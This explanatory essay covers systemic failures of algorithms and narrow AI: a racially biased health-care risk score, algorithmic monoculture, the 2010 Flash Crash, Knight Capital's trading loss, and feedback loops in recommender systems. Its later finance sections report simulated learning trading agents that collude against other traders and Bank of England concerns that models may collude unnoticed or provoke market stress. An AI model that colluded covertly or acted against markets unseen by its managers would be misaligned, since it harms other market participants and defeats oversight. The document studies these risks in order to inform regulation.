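One well-documented shared flaw was in an algorithm that US health-care providers used to choose patients for extra help with complex medical needs. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found that it used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. Because Black patients had less access to care, providers spent less on them than on equally sick White patients, and the algorithm gave them lower risk scores. According to *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health*, the algorithm guided chronic care management for over 70 million people.

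As with the Starbucks schedules, checking the outputs against the software's own objective would not have exposed the flaw. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* cites the study's estimate that, without the bias, the share of Black patients among those who got extra help would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Obermeyer's team studied the algorithm at only one academic medical centre, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes their caution that the findings might not apply elsewhere. But the vendor then repeated the analysis on its own national data from about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. The vendor and the researchers worked together on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

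A vendor can correct a flaw in every copy of its program by sending one update to all its customers. Buying from several vendors would have offered little protection if they had all used cost as the stand-in, because their programs could have made the same mistake about the same patients even with no code in common.

### Whether a shared algorithm excludes more people

Manish Raghavan, who helped prove the 2021 theorem, has since argued that critics exaggerate the dangers of monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) objects to the reasoning behind examples like the one with ten employers. If there are 100 applicants for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A candidate who comes second on a shared list loses the first job but gets the next. The comparison of 0.1 with 10⁻¹⁰ assumes that each employer hires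 everyone who passes a fixed standard, which would mean that independent errors create extra jobs.

This is a strong objection where the number of places is fixed, but a shared algorithm can still change who gets them. Hedden and Raghavan find that sharing an algorithm can make the exclusion of an entire racial or other social group more or less likely, depending on the algorithms available. If each one puts some group at the bottom of its ranking, a shared algorithm is certain to exclude a group, while a mixture of algorithms might not. If none is that biased, a shared algorithm cannot exclude a whole group, but a mixture can still do so by chance. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect when one algorithm determines every outcome. The health-care case supports this, since a study at one hospital exposed a problem that affected patients across the country.

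The objection is much weaker where places are not scarce. If classifiers at three hospitals miss the same tumour, no other patient gets a correct diagnosis as a result. Wrongly accusing one person of benefit fraud does not spare anyone else either. In such cases the original calculation holds, and a shared error leaves more people without a correct decision from anyone. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work because these fields are structured differently from hiring.

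They also accept that variety helps, because separate evaluators collectively have more information. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with independent scores hired better people than firms that shared one equally noisy score. A shared algorithm that averaged all the independent scores, known as an ensemble, did slightly better still. Sharing a ranking therefore does no damage if the ranking contains everyone's information. But averaging hiring managers' opinions would require asking every manager about every candidate, which could defeat the purpose of buying an algorithm.

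Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about learning over time most compelling. A recruitment platform that always shows the candidates who currently look best may stop showing a good one after a few recruiters happen to scroll past. If several platforms learn separately, that person has a separate chance of being discovered on each. Hedden and Raghavan proved, for a simplified choice between two options, that separate groups are eventually more likely to identify the better one. Real platforms reduce this problem by deliberately showing some options that look worse.

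Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom its rivals' shared algorithm overlooks. They cite a proof that, when firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings, total welfare is at least half of the best possible. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a simulated freight market in which language models made the decisions. The models' choices were extremely similar on the first day, but whether they stayed similar depended on how the market's prices, capacities and ratings responded.

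The same paper cites evidence that competition may not always produce variety. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found that in coordination games that rewarded players for making different choices, people diversified, but language models' choices stayed as similar as before. A firm that relies on the same model as its rivals to set its strategy may therefore miss profits it could have made by acting differently.

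### Training models that fail separately

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether a developer with one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. The answer depends on where the errors come from.

Some errors come from gaps in the data. Suppose one in every thousand applicants belongs to an unusual but qualified group. A random sample of 1,000 applicants has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group. If the sample misses the group, ten models trained on it may all reject the group, because nothing in the data shows that its members are qualified. With 7,000 applicants, the chance of missing the group falls below 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any training method needs a dataset that grows in proportion to log(1/γ) to reduce the probability of a joint failure to γ. In the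 example, each tenfold reduction takes about 2,300 more applicants.

Other errors come from random choices during training, such as the order in which the program sees the examples. Here, training again on the same data can help. The guarantee applies to algorithms that are "replicable" in a particular sense: if the random choices stay the same, training on two different samples gives a person the same prediction with probability at least 1 − r. Whether such an algorithm is wrong about someone depends mainly on the random choices, and each new run makes fresh ones. If a single run has a probability q, below one half, of being wrong about the person, the probability that k runs are all wrong is at most:

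**(2q + √r)ᵏ**

This bound holds for at least a fraction 1 − √r of the samples a developer might draw. With q = 10% and r = 1%, the probability that all five runs fail is at most 0.24% for at least 90% of samples.

Replicability requires a lot of data, so in most cases Cohen and colleagues recommend the simpler method of training each model on a separate part of the dataset. If each model has a 10% chance of being wrong about a person, the chance that three models trained this way are all wrong is 0.1%. Each part must be large enough to produce an accurate model. If the dataset cannot grow, each model learns from fewer examples and will usually be somewhat less accurate than one trained on all the data. Applicants benefit from the variety, but each employer gets a slightly less accurate model, so a vendor whose customers choose by accuracy has little reason to offer this method.

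## Trading algorithms and losses that outrun human response

The visa-test failure and the faulty care algorithm in Arkansas lasted long enough that people with the power to stop them could have done so if they had looked closely. Trading software can do damage in minutes. It sends orders without waiting for approval, other programs react immediately, and a firm can lose hundreds of millions of dollars before its engineers work out what has gone wrong.

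### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of such failures after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that systems with two features will eventually have a serious accident, however careful their operators are. First, their parts interact in complex ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see directly. Second, the parts are tightly coupled, meaning that there is no slack between them, so what happens in one directly and quickly affects the next.

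At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Another instrument seemed to indicate too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. Each problem was manageable alone, but the staff did not understand the combination until the reactor core had begun to melt.

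Perrow thought that complexity or tight coupling alone was much less dangerous than the two together. A university is complex, but there is usually time to correct a mistake in one department. Engineers understand how the parts of a dam affect each other, even though it is tightly coupled. He called accidents "normal" when they follow from the structure of a system, even if they are rare. The theory therefore identifies systems that are prone to accidents but doesn't predict when the next one will happen or how bad it will be.

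*Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) argues that even narrow AI systems are often both complex and tightly coupled. Nobody can read the rules inside a trained neural network or test its response to every situation it might meet. When something goes wrong, the cause could be a sensor, the training data, a deliberate attack or an ordinary bug. Operators may also fail to recognise near misses, and so lose the warnings that airlines and power stations learn from. The coupling is tight because a program on a computer network or in a financial market can act faster than a reactor, so a person supervising it may step in too late.

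Adding safety devices may not solve the problem. Maas points out that each monitor or automatic shutdown is another part that can fail or interact with the other parts, and that people who trust such devices may take more risks. Commercial pressure adds to the danger, because a team with a deadline may not report a small anomaly, and a company may keep an incident secret to avoid revealing how its product works.

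Maas allows two exceptions. A system is less prone to these accidents if human institutions slow the effects of its decisions. A court that uses software to inform sentences, for example, has time to look for errors before anyone acts on the software's output. The danger is also lower where everyone involved wants the system to be safe, as in health care or transport, because even rivals then have a reason to share what they learn. Neither exception applies to financial markets, where a firm can profit by acting before its competitors and has little reason to tell them about its mistakes.

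Slow institutions are only a partial exception, because a delay between a decision and its consequences helps only if someone uses it to check the decision. The British government took months or years to act on the results of the language test, and Michigan's benefit agency had plenty of time to check its fraud accusations. Not every narrow AI system meets Perrow's conditions, since tight coupling depends mostly on where people install the system. A classifier that labels chest scans may be just as opaque as a trading model, but a mistake about one patient does not immediately cause a mistake about the next.

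### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost and regained hundreds of billions of dollars in value in about half an hour. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated jointly. Their staffs' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), describes what happened, but the commissions themselves expressed no view on it.

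Traders were already nervous that day about economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 "E-mini" futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so selling it protects an investor who owns shares against a fall in the market. The company used a program with a fixed rule. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to the staff report quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

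Volume is often a reasonable guide to how much a market can absorb, because a large sale disturbs a busy market less than a quiet one. But volume also counts trades between people who don't intend to keep what they buy. Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding large positions. They soon needed to sell what they had bought, often to one another, which the staff report called a "hot potato" effect. Each resale raised the volume, and with it the number of contracts the selling program was supposed to sell. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) attributes the crash to this loop.

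A simple calculation shows when such a loop would get out of hand. Suppose that each contract the program sells leads to *k* contracts of volume over the next minute, counting the sale itself and any reselling. The extra sales it causes in the following minute are then:

**extra sales = 0.09 × k**

If *k* is 5, each sale leads to another 45% as large, then one 20% as large, and the effect dies out after adding about 80% to the original sale. If *k* is above about 11, each round of sales is larger than the last until the program runs out of contracts to sell or something interrupts it. The value of *k* depends on what other firms' programs do. A fund company that tested the program in a calm market, where *k* was low, would have seen nothing wrong.

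Some of the selling spread to the stock market through arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between related markets. They bought the cheap futures and sold shares or funds that track the S&P 500. This kind of trading is usually useful because it keeps prices consistent, but here it also put downward pressure on stock prices. Preliminary figures in SEC and CFTC (2010) show the S&P 500 index down 1.8% for the day at 2:00, 4.4% at 2:40 and 8.6% between 2:45 and 2:47.

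In the worst four and a half minutes of the fall, from 2:41 to 2:45:27, the E-mini's price dropped by more than 5%, according to the passage of the staff report that Mother Jones (2010) reproduced. In the last 14 seconds, high-frequency traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but the total they held rose by only about 200. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that orders to buy the futures had shrunk from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million. Trading volume, the measure the selling program used, was very high even though hardly anyone wanted to buy and keep the contracts.

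At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then held an auction to find a new starting price, as it does each morning. Prices steadied and soon began to rise. The fund company's program kept selling until 2:51 as the market recovered.

Many individual shares and funds kept falling after the futures had turned. Some of the selling came from stop-loss orders, which investors leave with a broker to sell automatically if a price drops below a chosen level. With few buyers left, some of these orders went through at absurd prices. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back near their earlier levels by 3:08.

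### Who or what caused it

The fund company whose selling program has received most of the public blame had made a sale of similar size within the previous year without causing a crash. For that earlier sale, it used human traders and several programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May the whole sale took about 20 minutes. The size of the sale therefore cannot explain the crash by itself. The program's selling rule and the unsettled market also mattered.

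During the investigation, regulators drew attention to one firm that had executed only sell orders between 2:32 and 2:51, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The brokerage Themis Trading instead blamed high-frequency traders, arguing that their frantic reselling created the volume that made the program finish so quickly. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit".

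The figures that Themis quotes imply that about 424,000 contracts changed hands between 2:41 and 2:44. The program's 9% target would have meant selling about 38,000 of them, but the staff report put its sales at only about 35,000 for the whole 13 minutes to 2:45. Either the program fell well short of its target during the worst of the crash, or the volume figure counts each contract twice, once for the buyer and once for the seller. If it fell short, the feedback from volume was weaker than the usual account suggests.

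Kirilenko and colleagues used records identifying the account behind every E-mini trade over four days. They compared how high-frequency traders responded to price changes, second by second, before and during the crash, and found no difference. The traders were operating normally, but their strategies could not absorb a sale of this size. The combined holdings of all the short-term intermediaries, including slower market makers, never exceeded 6,000 contracts during the four days, whereas the program was trying to sell 75,000.

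Other researchers have disputed details that affect how much the seller was to blame. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller had only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them, which would make it hard to say that the seller drove the price down. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the seller's own trades, found that about half of its orders instead sold immediately at the best price available. They also suggested that the link between the futures and the funds that track the index may have broken down, which would have cut the futures market off from buyers elsewhere.

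In 2015, US prosecutors alleged that Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, had also contributed to the crash. They charged him with using software to place large E-mini sell orders that he intended to cancel. Such "spoofing" creates a false impression that many people want to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing the following year, but it remains unclear how much his orders contributed to the crash.

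Much of this dispute is about responsibility, so it could continue even if everyone agreed on the mechanism. The crash probably needed several of these causes at once. A slower sale, a calmer day or more patient buyers might each have prevented it. This is close to what Perrow called a normal accident, because most of the programs did what their owners wanted and no firm could have found the danger by testing only its own software.

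### Knight Capital loses $460 million

On 1 August 2012, trading software failed at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its competitors played no part in the failure. The program, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), it bought and sold hundreds of millions of shares that nobody had ordered.

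The trouble began with code called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it from sending more orders once a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. The change did no harm for seven years because nothing activated the old code.

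In the summer of 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. The programmers intended to replace Power Peg with new code, and they reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. Starting on 27 July, technicians copied the new code onto SMARS's eight servers in stages. One technician missed a server. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed. The flag would now activate the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

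From about 8:01 on the morning the scheme began, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff did not usually read them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Once trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders for trades that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but that information did not reach SMARS. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

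Soon after the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by more than $2 million a second on average that morning. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted ones came from, and the monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy.

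Because the problems had started on the day the new code went into use, the engineers removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made things worse, because those servers still contained Power Peg, and the reused flag now activated it there as well. Knight had no written procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and it looked for the cause while orders were still going out.

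The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. Knight had also had a warning the previous October, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to set real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem but did not review whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. Without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the market (SEC, 2013).

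### One faulty program and many working ones

In both events, prices jumped for no apparent reason and people struggled to keep up, but the causes were different. Knight's fault was inside one firm, and its engineers could have found it by comparing the files on eight servers. The danger in 2010 came from how different firms' programs affected one another, so each firm could have checked every line of its own code and still missed it.

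This also makes Knight a less clear example of a normal accident. Perrow distinguished accidents that follow foreseeably from the failure of a part from those in which several failures interact unexpectedly. The missed server seems to be the first kind, and it would be wrong to call an accident unavoidable if a second technician could have prevented it. But the server did harm only because of a reused flag and a counter moved seven years earlier, and the obvious repair spread the fault. Knight could easily have avoided the trigger, but understanding the failure in time to stop it was much harder.

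Knight bore most of the losses from its failure, although its trades also moved prices for others. In 37 stocks, it accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%, so some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones. In the Flash Crash, by contrast, the disruption spread from E-mini futures to funds and shares, affecting investors who had never traded those futures.

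In both cases, noticing the problem was not enough to end it. Knight's staff saw the position early but needed most of an hour to stop it. During the Flash Crash, the price of the futures fell a further 1.7% in the 15 seconds a person might take to read a screen. Halving human reaction time would have helped at Knight but would have made little difference in Chicago, where a machine had to halt trading.

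### What learning adds

The fund company's program and Knight's router both followed rules that people had written, so neither failure was due to machine learning. The failures show that speed and tight coupling are dangerous even without learning, but they provide no direct evidence about programs that work out their own strategies.

Trading programs that learn pose a different problem, because they can develop behaviour that no one programmed or wanted. Reviewing the code, as Knight should have done, would not expose this behaviour, since the learning code itself may be correct. Researchers have so far studied the problem mainly in simulations.

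*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, draws on a study published as a European Central Bank working paper and describes a simple game about an investment fund. Several AI investors each decide whether to keep their shares in the fund or redeem them for cash. The right choice depends on economic fundamentals, such as how well the fund's investments are likely to do, and on what the other investors do. If everyone else leaves at once, an investor who stays can lose out, as savers who are slow to withdraw can in a bank run.

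Some of the investors used Q-learning, a form of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a number, called a Q-value, for how good it expects each action to be. It usually picks the action with the highest number, but sometimes tries another at random. After each round, it adjusts the number for the action it took. In a game where each round stands alone, the rule is:

**new Q = old Q + α × (pay-off − old Q)**

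Here α (alpha) is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. If α is 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the latest result. In longer games, the program also counts the rewards it expects to earn later.

The Q-learning investors all redeemed, even when strong fundamentals gave them no reason to. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. Redeeming brought a small, certain return, while staying sometimes brought nothing because the fund defaulted. Each default lowered the program's estimate of the value of staying. Once that estimate fell below the value of redeeming, the program rarely stayed, so it had few chances to correct an estimate that was too low.

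Suppose redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 1.5 nine times out of ten and otherwise nothing. Staying is worth 1.35 on average, so a patient investor should stay. If α is 0.5 and the program starts with the correct estimate of 1.35, a single default cuts the estimate to 0.675, and the program switches to redeeming. If α is 0.1, the switch takes three defaults in a row, which is rare, but a program that plays thousands of rounds will probably go through such a run eventually. The program corrects an estimate that is too high because it keeps acting on it, but one that is too low can last indefinitely unless the program keeps experimenting.

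The investors learned separately but made the same mistake because they learned in the same way, so a shared error does not require shared code or data. The error also persisted when each investor had some private, imperfect information about fundamentals.

Anand and colleagues then replaced the Q-learning programs with large language models. The language models never redeemed when fundamentals were strong, but they were hard to predict when fundamentals were in the middle range. Economic theory allows two outcomes in that range, because staying is best if the others stay and leaving is best if the others leave. Identical models with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do, and so made different choices. Private information helped the language models by bringing their expectations closer together.

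These results come from an artificial game. Real firms can set limits on a program, retrain it or switch it off, and they would probably notice one that always sold. The pattern also depends on how the programs learn, as the results with language models show. The experiment is evidence that learning software can cause a run without bad news even when it works correctly, but it doesn't measure how likely such a run is in a real market.

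### Learning to coordinate

Learning programs can also coordinate in ways that benefit their owners at other people's expense. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, simulated a market in which several programs acting as speculators had private information about an asset and learned to trade by trial and error. Without communicating or being instructed to cooperate, the programs learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which kept their profits high.

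In the study, the programs reached this result in two ways. In some conditions, they learned that aggressive trading would provoke the others to trade aggressively too, so holding back was more profitable. In others, a few bad results in a noisy market led them to stop trading aggressively altogether, much as default led the simulated fund investors to stop staying in the fund. Anand and colleagues stress that coordination made all the speculators better off, while the fund investors reached an outcome that was bad for all of them.

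Coordination of this kind is harmful even if it never causes a crash, because prices reflect less of what the speculators know and everyone who trades with them gets a worse deal. It is also hard to prosecute, because laws against collusion usually require an agreement. More recent work by Dou and Goldstein also covers instability. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports that well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate "positive-feedback" investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. A group that pushed a price up together could sell to these investors near the top. When the price then fell, the investors would sell too and deepen the fall.

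The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) considers how such behaviour might affect a whole market. Its main concern about trading is that firms may take increasingly similar positions because they use the same models or data, or because the designs of their models converge. If a shock then forces many of them to sell at once, each sale lowers the price and puts pressure on the rest to sell. This could happen even if every firm managed its own risks sensibly, because none has much reason to consider what happens when the others act the same way.

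The Bank also warns that a model could learn that it makes more money when markets are under stress, and then act to make stress more likely. A model could also exploit weaknesses in other firms' strategies, or learn to collude without its managers noticing. Managers may struggle to notice, since about half of the firms in a 2024 survey said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used.

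The Bank wants to monitor these possibilities but does not estimate their probability. It also says AI could help firms measure their risks better, so that fewer would have to sell in a crisis, and that more customised investment products could make their positions less alike. Autonomous AI trading did not yet appear to be widespread when the Bank was writing, but Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning already makes up 60 to 70% of share trading volume in the United States and other large markets. Both claims can be true if most of those programs use machine learning for forecasts but follow trading rules set by people, as the Bank says is the case at many firms.

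Jonathan Hall, a member of the same committee, has since warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

### Crashes before computers, and the recovery in 2010

A sceptic could reply that markets crashed long before anyone automated them. In October 1929, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell almost 13% one day and nearly 12% the next, with people doing all the selling. That was worse than anything in May 2010, and the effects lasted for years. Human traders panic, copy each other and borrow too much, so removing the computers would not prevent crashes.

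This is correct, and it rules out the claim that automation is the main reason markets crash. It also shows that a slow crash can be larger than a fast one, since having hours or days to respond did not save investors in 1929. Automation increases how much can happen before anyone can intervene. Clerks at a pre-war broker who misread an instruction could not have made 4 million mistaken trades before mid-morning. Based on the learning simulations, programs may also sell when people would have no reason to panic, although nobody has yet shown this in a real market.

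The other objection is that the Flash Crash did little lasting damage because prices recovered within the hour. This is true for people who held their shares all afternoon. The quick rebound is also good evidence that the fall did not reflect new information about the companies.

But a recovery in the price does not undo a trade. Suppose an investor owned shares worth $10,000 and had left a stop-loss order to sell if they fell by 10%. If the order went through when hardly anyone was buying, the shares might have sold for $5,000, and the investor would have had to pay nearly $10,000 to buy them back at 3:08. Exchanges later cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from the earlier ones, but this sale would have stood because its price was only 50% lower. The buyer gained what this investor lost, so society as a whole lost less than the sum of the individual losses, but a large amount of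 money still moved arbitrarily between people who had done nothing unusual.

The recovery could also have taken longer. It began when an automatic pause gave buyers a chance to return, with more than an hour of normal trading left. If the same fall had started a few minutes before the market closed, many investors would have had to wait until the next morning, and funds would have valued their holdings at the depressed prices. Regulators have since introduced more trading halts, partly for this reason.

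Knight's losses did not reverse. The firm had to sell its unwanted shares and buy back the ones it had sold, at whatever prices it could get. It needed an emergency investment of about $400 million within days, and by the following July it had merged with a competitor.

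## Systems that change the behaviour they learn from

The simulated fund investors that stopped holding shares also stopped collecting evidence about what holding them was worth. Many narrow systems restrict their own data in a similar way. A bank learns about repayment only from the people it lends to, and a video platform learns what people like only from the videos it shows them. When developers retrain such a system on its latest records, they are using data that its earlier outputs helped produce. This feedback loop makes the effect of even a small change hard to predict.

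### Why a test on past data misses the loop

Developers usually test a model on past cases left out of its training data, and score it by how closely its predictions match what happened. This works for rain, because a forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, but it can fail when people act on a prediction in ways that change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions "performative" if they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. In one of its examples, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

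The bank cannot tell from its old records how many of these people will default at the new rate, because it charged them the old one. A video platform has the same problem with videos it has hardly ever shown. Neither can collect the data it needs until the new system is in use.

### A campaign against late-night viewing

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, ran a campaign to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform built a randomised experiment into the campaign, and Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed it in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

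Like X and Facebook, the platform ranks posts by a weighted score of predicted responses. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, it added a fixed bonus to the scores of the reminder videos between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear and ended for each user once one had appeared. A typical user's feed contains about 400 videos a day, so the campaign changed at most about one in 400 recommendations, on a single day for each user.

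The researchers compared 100,000 users who were eligible for the bonus with 100,000 who were not. During the campaign, from 29 April to 6 May, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the first group, and total use was 2.18% higher. A separate analysis by week, which gives slightly lower figures for the campaign itself, followed both groups for another eight weeks:

| Period | Late-night use | Total use |
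|---|---|---|
| Campaign | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| Week 1 | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| Week 4 | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| Week 8 | +3.6% | No clear effect |

The late-night increase is well supported. Even in week 8, the 95% interval based on the standard error is about 1.8% to 5.4%. The evidence from the later figures for total use is much weaker. Their margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points, so they are barely distinguishable from zero.

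Only 18.5% of the eligible users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. If the whole effect came through people who received a reminder because of the bonus, their late-night use rose by about 93%. That figure is probably too high, because it compares the rise with the average user's late-night viewing, and people who are on the app at 1 a.m. watch more than average at that hour. Even so, the effect would be very large for one clip of under 30 seconds.

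The reminder may have worked as intended for some people. Among users who had not used the app late at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the eligible group, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

### How a reminder to sleep could increase viewing

Luo and colleagues propose that the system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content. It rarely showed them such videos, so their records contained little evidence of the mistake. The campaign put a celebrity in their feeds, and their responses provided the missing evidence. After the bonus ended, the updated system continued to choose videos that suited them better.

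In the formal version, the system's estimate of a user's taste moves part of the way towards the truth:

**new estimate = old estimate + ω × (true preference − old estimate)**

Here ω (omega) is between 0 and 1, and is larger when the new data are more informative. Changing the feed has a cost, so the platform does it only if the estimate moves by more than some threshold. Suppose celebrity videos make up 2% of a user's feed, the user would prefer 6%, and the threshold is one percentage point. If routine data have an ω of 0.1, the estimate rises to 2.4%. That change is below the threshold, in the "inaction zone", so the feed stays as it is. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate rises to 4% and the feed changes.

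Several tests support this account. The mix of videos in people's feeds changed, and the change lasted. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos was 3.9% higher in the eligible group (about 4.07% of the feed, up from 3.92%), while the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment tended to gain the most. Viewing of live broadcasts, which a different part of the app recommends, did not increase, which counts against the idea that the celebrities had simply made people like the platform more.

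The videos might also have advertised celebrity entertainment, which should have made people more likely to watch celebrity-related videos when the feed offered them. But people became more likely to watch what they were offered in nearly every category, with no clear link to celebrity content. Luo and colleagues think better matching within each category explains this, though they accept they cannot fully exclude a general advertising effect.

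Other results fit the theory less well. The share of celebrity entertainment itself was 0.6% higher after the campaign, a much smaller rise than for games. The theory also predicts the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates have that pattern, but the differences between groups are small enough to be due to chance.

A change of habit could also explain the increase. The ranking depends partly on the time of day, so people who got used to watching later would see more of whatever the system recommends at that hour, even if its estimate of their tastes had not changed. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would repeat people's earlier viewing patterns instead of changing the mix, but this does not rule out a change in when they watched. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence of the increase than of its cause. It also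 did not measure sleep or well-being, so the harm to users is unknown.

### When repeated retraining settles

Developers often respond to changing data by retraining. Each new model then changes the data again, and the theory of performative prediction describes where this process ends up. Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model back. They proved that repeated retraining settles at a single stable point if:

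**ε < γ / β**

The sensitivity, ε (epsilon), is the most the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty for wrong predictions. γ (gamma) is the minimum curvature of this penalty, and β (beta) limits how quickly its slope can change as the model or the data change. When the model predicts a single number and the penalty is the squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1, which means that a change in the prediction must change the outcome by a smaller amount. If ε is at or above the limit, retraining can fail to settle.

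Suppose a platform predicts how many minutes a day a group of users will spend on one kind of video, and fills their feeds accordingly. They would watch for 10 minutes if the prediction were zero, and each predicted minute adds ε minutes of viewing. Retraining sets the next prediction to the amount they watched:

**θ(t+1) = 10 + εθ(t)**

Here θ(t) (theta) is the prediction after t rounds of retraining. If it settles, the old and new predictions are equal, which gives θ = 10/(1 − ε). Starting from a prediction of 10 minutes, the results are:

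| Rounds of retraining | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 | ε = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 19 | 21 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 27.1 | 33.1 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 68.6 | 185.3 |
| Eventually | 20 | 100 | Grows without limit |

After one round, the predictions for 0.9 and 1.1 differ by only two minutes, which ordinary variation in viewing could hide. Small errors matter even when ε is below 1, since a developer who estimated it at 0.9, give or take 0.05, would have to allow for a final figure anywhere from 67 to 200 minutes. The selling loop in the Flash Crash had a similar threshold.

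With ε at 1.1, the formula gives more than 24 hours of viewing a day after 28 rounds. Real growth would stop long before that because people would get bored. The response would weaken as viewing increased, and the final amount of viewing would depend on when it weakened, which early data would not show.

Retraining can also make a system's predictions swing back and forth. If a navigation app sent every driver to whichever of two roads it predicted would be empty, that road would fill up, and after retraining the app would send everyone to the other.

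Retraining can settle on a bad result. Suppose a borrower's chance of default is 5% plus 0.8 times the risk the bank predicts, because the bank charges more when it predicts a higher risk. If the bank starts by predicting zero, retraining raises the prediction to 5%, 9%, 12.2% and so on, until it settles at 25%. The prediction then matches the default rate, and a test on recent data would show nothing wrong. But if the bank had kept predicting zero, only 5% of borrowers would have defaulted, and the average squared error would have been 0.05 instead of about 0.19.

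Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the stable model is close to the best one when the data respond only weakly to the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the stable model can be arbitrarily far from the best one. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, adds that which stable model the developers reach can depend on the model they started with.

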